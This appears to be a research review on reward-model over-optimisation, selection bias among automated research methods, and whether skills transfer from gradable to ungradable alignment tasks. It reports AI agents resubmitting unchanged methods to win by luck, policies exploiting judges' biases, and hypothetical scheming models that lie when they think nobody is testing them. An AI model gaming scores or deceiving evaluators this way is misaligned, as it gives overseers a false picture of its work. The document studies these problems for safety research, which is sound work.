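The value falls once a confusing plan is likely to be present, since the judge picks that plan regardless of its quality. It recovers at 1,000 plans, because about ten of them are confusing and the judge picks one of the better plans among those ten. But if confusing plans were also two units worse than the others, perhaps because they were written confusingly to hide a flaw, the best of 1,000 would be worth about −0.9, less than a plan picked at random. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a theoretical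 analysis that found the same variety of curves: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

The paper also describes a real case in which changing a prompt raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on a measure of how well its stated reasons matched the expected ones. The model had picked up the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

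### Over-optimisation in training

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. The policy moves towards high-scoring outputs, and the next round of outputs comes from the new position. Researchers often measure the distance it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the trained policy writes exactly as the original did and grows as it produces text that the original rarely would. Always keeping the best of n outputs is equivalent to a policy with a KL divergence of

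ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 4.0 for n = 150.

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People's judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so a reward model with six billion weights stood in for the human. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised against a small model and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's reward followed

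best-of-n: reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reward = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. To take invented values, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 10 outputs is worth 0.83, the best of 150 is worth 1.00, and the best of 60,000 is worth 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000.

They explained the two coefficients by different kinds of error. They linked α to ordinary noise, which makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score, as in the formula S/(1 + s²). This noise can't make the true reward fall, so they attributed most of the decline, and most of β, to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

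This distinction affects how much retraining the reward model on fresh labels can help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the true reward but does not reduce the loss in α. Because the gain is logarithmic, going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to 100. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes gains that shrink with each round of retraining.

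Gao and colleagues found that a policy with six billion weights over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is encouraging for developers who expect to train stronger AI researchers. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down for a model that can deliberately manipulate its evaluator. Their experiment also treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so it left out any gap between what human raters say and what people really want.

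*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the laws to methods that train a policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs without a separate model as judge, and correcting for the length of answers didn't remove it.

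What Gao and colleagues couldn't describe neatly was the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the KL divergence. The reason for the first limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. Even a developer who learned everything about them could do no better than pick the best of 2M, and the best of many draws improves very slowly.

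To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, ln M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80.3%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly. If the law is right, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%.

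That would help a field with few experts, but only comparisons relevant to the new problem count. If a developer has 10,000 comparisons and only one compared plan in 1,000 is relevant to a new research problem, the suggested KL limit is about ln 10, or 2.3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 26 plans. This is a rough guide at best, because the theory is most accurate for large numbers. Aouad and colleagues also tested selection and a reweighting of sampled outputs, but did not update any policy's weights or use human preferences.

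### The best of about 150 methods

The August study of automated researchers was a real search of this kind. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the best of about 150 methods biases their figures upwards.

They don't estimate the size of the bias, but we can do so roughly. Their benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 7% of the gap to a perfect score. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors, the best would still appear to beat the average by about 19% of the gap. The actual bias was probably smaller, because the methods did differ and the overall score combined several benchmarks. Luck can't explain the 96% score on reward hacking.

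Luck could matter more for the 26% score on sycophancy. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the weakest benchmark, on which the best method closed only about 8% of the gap. If that 8% had a standard error of 7 percentage points, one standard error of good luck would raise the overall score from 26% to 32%, and the same amount of bad luck would lower it to 13%. Searching for the highest geometric mean will tend to select methods that were lucky on their weakest benchmark.

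The agents that resubmitted unchanged methods were deliberately exploiting luck. One of them reasoned that it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model, which makes replication the rational move". That reasoning is sound if only the score counts. Keeping the best of ten runs of the same model raises the expected score by 1.54 standard errors without improving the model.

In two single-run comparisons, the benchmarks were also a poor guide to which method would do better in the audit. Chen and colleagues reran two searches with an extra rule that an AI judge had to rate each proposal as sufficiently surprising before training. On sycophancy, the winning method beat the ordinary search's method on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the winner only matched the ordinary search's method on the benchmarks but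 was far safer in the audit.

### What the remedies can repair

The remedy that needs the fewest extra evaluations is to score the top outputs again. In the example with 150 plans and s = 1, a developer could score the top ten a second time, independently, and rank them by the average of both scores. These ten extra evaluations would raise the expected value of the winner from 1.87 to about 2.1. Scoring all 150 plans twice would raise it only to 2.16.

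Once a second score has helped to choose the winner, it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, so the developer needs a third score used only for that estimate. Chen and colleagues, for example, used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept Petri for the final test.

When there isn't enough data to set some aside, statisticians use cross-fitting. They pick the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another, then swap the two parts. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections in simulations based partly on online product tests. Cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, and leaving the winner's score uncorrected worked best when they were very different. The leading candidates after a long search are usually similar, which favors cross-fitting.

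Shrinkage multiplies each score by the fraction of it expected to reflect true quality, which is 1/(1 + s²) in the simple case. If the noise is the same for every candidate, this corrects the estimates without changing the ranking, but it can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. In the earlier example with ten unusual plans, shrinkage lowers the unusual winner's score from 4.9 to 0.49 and the familiar runner-up's from 2.9 to 2.35, so the familiar plan wins. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model that adapts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment.

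The developer has to know how noisy the scores are, and can find out by scoring the same output several times. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 score short stories repeatedly, its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. But, as with human raters, repeated scoring reveals only the errors that change between scorings, so a consistent bias will still count as quality in the calculation.

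The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that each judge's score contains a random error, which changes with each scoring, and a bias, which is the same every time a given plan is scored. Each has a variance of 1. The developer again picks the best of 150 plans.

| Evaluation | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one scoring | 4.59 | 1.53 |
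| One judge, average of ten scorings | 3.84 | 1.83 |
| One judge, unlimited scorings | 3.75 | 1.87 |
| Five judges with identical biases | 3.93 | 1.79 |
| Five judges whose biases correlate at 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.97 |
| Five judges with unrelated biases | 3.13 | 2.24 |

Five judges with unrelated biases who each score a plan once do better than one judge who scores it any number of times. If the five have identical biases, they do no better than one of them scoring it five times. Different AI judges probably fall between these cases, since *LitReview Arena* found that two from different companies shared a preference for fluent text. A panel that mixes an AI judge, a human expert and an experiment should have less correlated biases than a panel of five language models.

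Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem either. In the first row, a developer who measured the random error by repeated scoring would conclude that two-thirds of the variation in scores came from real differences in quality. They would then shrink the winner's score from 4.59 to 3.06, which is still twice its true quality.

Ye and Benton's experiment supports this to some extent. During training, they averaged three gradings of each plan and six of each story, which reduced the noise and brought the cheap judge's scores closer to the expert's. Policies still over-optimised against that judge, often within a few hundred steps, so random noise can't have been the main problem. Using judges that reason before they score may not solve this either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, these judges beat answer-only judges on ordinary tests, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses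 during training.

Limiting the search is the only remedy that gives some protection against an unidentified bias, because a policy that has changed less is less likely to have come to exploit it. Stopping early may also sacrifice little performance. Across Chen and colleagues' ten main runs, agents reached about 80% of the final score in the first quarter of the search. In the week-long run on Qwen2.5-72B, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

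It is hard to know where to set the limit. Ye and Benton found that the point of over-optimisation varied a great deal between runs, so a limit based on one run may be too loose for another. Regular checks against an expert's scores, like theirs, can adapt to each run, but they detect only faults the expert can see.

Replication also would not expose a flaw that all the tests share. Retraining a winning method with new random starting values shows whether it won by luck, and testing it on new questions shows whether it was suited only to the old ones.

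## Whether skill trained on gradable tasks carries over to ungradable ones

A developer could train a model on tasks with reliable scores, such as coding, mathematics and predicting experimental results, and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that nobody can score well, such as deciding what a set of experiments shows about a model's safety. If the skill carries over, the developer can do without an evaluator for those tasks instead of repairing a noisy or biased one. The shortage of training signals for alignment research would then matter much less, because checkable tasks are plentiful.

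### Why it might work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the expectation that skill will carry over in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argues from the early history of language models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at that text did little for its performance on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things that nobody had trained it for, such as a rough linear regression when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices to continue. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course, since it began with maths contests, moved on to code and now covers many other tasks.

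Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but he gave no figures. He put a 90% chance on AI matching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He said his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If he is wrong, he expects models to master the verifiable tasks and only part of the rest.

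The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect because next-word prediction can train a model on any text, including essays, arguments and research papers, while a verifiable reward works only for tasks that can be checked. A developer can therefore add thousands of checkable tasks without including any ungradable ones. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that models write well because of transfer. They think the quality comes from training on similar tasks with human feedback or AI criticism.

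*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, largely agrees with Amodei that skills often carry over beyond the tasks a model trained on, although they work less well there. It adds that more tasks are at least partly verifiable than people think. For example, a program can check whether the code behind a safety assessment runs and whether the statistics are right, leaving open what the results mean.

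Carlsmith wants to measure how far skill carries over before relying on it. He notes that people often judge work partly by how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Similarly, people can evaluate an AI system's work partly by studying how its behaviour extends from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. A developer could sort physics problems into three levels of difficulty, train a model on level 1, grade it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how it would do on level 3, where nobody can grade the answers.

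Carlsmith says relying on this carry-over doesn't work if the model is scheming, because it could behave well wherever it expects a check. One commenter on his essay thinks the problem is wider. At levels 1 and 2, people recognise good answers, so a model that has learned to give good answers will get the same scores as one that has learned to give answers people like, and the two will differ only at level 3.

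### Predicting honesty tests and designing one

In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent is trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and a program can check its predictions. The true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks look closely related, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models lie.

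Whether an agent that accurately predicts test results has learned what it needs to design a good test depends on the tests it predicts. Suppose half of the models it studies are honest, and the other half lie when they think nobody is testing them. The models recognise 95 of the 100 existing tests as tests, so every model lies about 1% of the time on those. On the other five, the honest models still lie 1% of the time and the rest lie 30% of the time. An agent that always predicts 1%, because it has never considered that a model might recognise a test, is right 97.5% of the time. Learning this would improve its accuracy by at most 2.5 points, yet it is what the agent most needs to know to design a good test.

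If 50 of the 100 tests were well disguised, the same agent would be right only 75% of the time, and training would give it a much stronger incentive to learn the difference. But to build that collection, the developer would have to know which tests models recognise, which is a large part of the true task. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that such a training task can be no better than the honesty tests behind it.

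They separate three assumptions that the transfer needs.

1. Agents that predict honesty results well also design good tests. This fails if the existing tests share a flaw.
2. The link between the two skills survives the move from training to real use. It could break if the next model lies in ways that no earlier model did. An agent might still predict its scores on the old tests, while the new tests it designs look for the wrong thing.
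3. The agent stays as good at its work in real use as it was in training. It might not, for example, if its projects become much longer.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because a developer can keep training the agent on data from its real use. The first is harder to check. A developer could measure it by grading the agent's test designs, but if those grades were reliable, the developer could train on them directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result, or develop a better method of grading the true task. If the better method takes too many resources to use at every step, developers might still train the agent on the task that is easier to grade and use the better method for occasional checks.

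### Does empirical feedback teach judgement?

The sharpest objection to Carlsmith's optimism about empirical alignment research comes from a commenter who thinks ordinary experiments depend on conceptual judgement that empirical feedback doesn't train.

In his example from brain chemistry, he wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and he found two answers in the literature, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. He believes the shorter figure measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. The scientists had assumed that it leaves by reabsorption, but most of it drifts away. Repeating the two experiments would produce the same two numbers, so a reward for reproducing published results would give an agent full credit for both and no credit for noticing that one of them measures something else.

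Carlsmith agrees that normal science needs a lot of this kind of thinking. He replies that automation depends on whether people can evaluate a proposed idea, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test. If an AI system suggested that the chemical drifts away, biologists could probably test that too. He adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at this kind of thinking, because they want it to do biology and other sciences.

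The commenter answers that a researcher can usually check an idea that a model says is missing from a paper, but if the model reports that the paper looks fine, she can't tell whether it has missed something. Carlsmith thinks that, unless models are scheming, getting them to point out missing ideas is about as hard as getting good suggestions in other fields, such as a neural network design that makes training cheaper. The commenter roughly accepted this but doubted that heavy reinforcement learning would make models good at either.

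Their remaining disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Both think a model trained only on empirical feedback could lack judgement. Carlsmith hopes this would also hold back commercially valuable science, so that companies would have to fix it. That hope is weaker if capabilities research can progress with cruder feedback. Carlsmith also warns that companies may automate capabilities research well before the other sciences, which would leave little time to use what they learn from those sciences.

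### From maths to conversation

The cleanest measurement of transfer from checkable to fuzzy tasks concerns chatbots. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts and whether the reward came from checking the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences. Another language model, acting as judge, then compared each copy's replies to open-ended requests with a reference model's. The last two columns show how often the judge preferred the copy's reply.

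| Training | Maths problems | Coding problems | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, answers checked | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, answers checked | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

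Training on checked maths answers helped with conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, the untrained copy scored 4.3%, the maths-trained copy 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%, so maths training recovered 45% of the performance gap between the untrained and chat-trained copies. On Arena-Hard, it recovered 71%. Learning what a conversation looks like can't fully explain the gain, because a copy trained to imitate 5,000 conversations scored only 2.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Longer or better-formatted replies don't fully explain the remaining gap either. When Yin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, the chat-trained copy still led the maths-trained copy by 77.0% to 62.8%.

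Adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions, 230,000 in all, from many subjects. It scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests. This counts against the simplest version of Amodei's argument, in which more and broader training on checkable tasks also improves performance on uncheckable ones. However, most of the questions came from science and engineering, so the collection was much narrower than one a large AI company can assemble.

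Skill carried over better from ungradable tasks to gradable ones. The copy trained only on chat, without seeing a reference answer, nearly matched the maths-trained copy on maths and coding. Shao and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between long reports and short answers in research agents. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode something about correct reasoning. A developer with a reliable reward for fuzzy research would therefore do well to use it, but alignment research lacks one.

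The results may also overstate how well skill would transfer to research. Conversation is a fuzzy task, but people judge it fairly well, and the team could measure transfer only because a usable score existed. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which training on reasoning also helped with tasks that don't seem to need reasoning. Its own method relies less on transfer because it turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. To apply that method to research plans, someone would still have to know which choice is right.

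### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what current agents can do when nobody scores their progress. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so that the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

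For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, GPUs for experiments, and open access to the web. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension, and a request for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

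The agents did badly at deciding what their results meant and what to do next. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents quickly dropped these hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". It had more than four days left but never changed direction again.

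The agents had access to AI reviewers that found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the criticism didn't help much. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and each left more than half of its credit unspent. The AI reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for training, but they can't say whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

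Encouragingly, the agents didn't cheat in any significant way. They started with more marketable claims but withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them, so their weakness was not dishonesty about results.

By contrast, in Anthropic's August study, agents that also ran on Opus 4.8 beat human researchers' proposals when a benchmark scored every attempt. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that the agents relied on the score for things they couldn't do themselves, such as judging when to give up on an idea.

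Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. To check whether the agent software was to blame, they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas. It produced another paper with too little evidence and no new contribution. More capable models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

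The experiment measures the gap between the agents' skill on checkable tasks and on fuzzy ones at one point in time. It involved no training, so it can't show whether more training on checkable tasks would narrow the gap.

### Tests that could settle it

A direct test would train one copy of a model on checkable research tasks, leave a second copy without that training, and have both attempt unpublished questions like those of Kirgis and colleagues, where experts can grade the results. If training raised the share of acceptable papers from 10% to 30%, each copy would need to write about 60 papers, one per question, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to $3,000 per paper, the model credit for 120 papers could cost $360,000, and the researchers who supplied the 60 questions would have to spend days on reviews. Having them choose the better of the two papers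 on each question would probably reduce the number of papers needed, since a comparison gives more information than a yes or no on whether each paper is acceptable.

Bowkis and colleagues propose drawing questions from research completed after a model's training data ends, which would take fewer resources. Researchers could train models on several different checkable tasks and see which training helps most with these projects. More such projects would be available for older, weaker models, because their data ends earlier. Another proposal is to give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from part of a finished project, then compare how well the agent and people continue the project. Gong and colleagues' work on predicting researchers' next decisions is a partial version of this, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

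Success on completed projects would leave some doubt about whether a skill carries over to ungradable tasks. Completed projects have known answers because someone found a way to check them, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about judgements that nobody has found a way to check. Failure would be more informative, since a skill that doesn't carry over to research with known answers is unlikely to carry over to research without them.

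Tasks that experts can grade but novices can't would provide a closer test. A team could train one copy of a model on checkable tasks and another on novices' ratings, then have experts grade both on the same specialist problems. If the first copy did better, that would be evidence that skill can carry over to work the model's supervisors can't judge. Carlsmith suggests similar tests for conceptual work, where even experts disagree. Researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI system finds them, or have it forecast what happens in a simulated society and then run the simulation to check.
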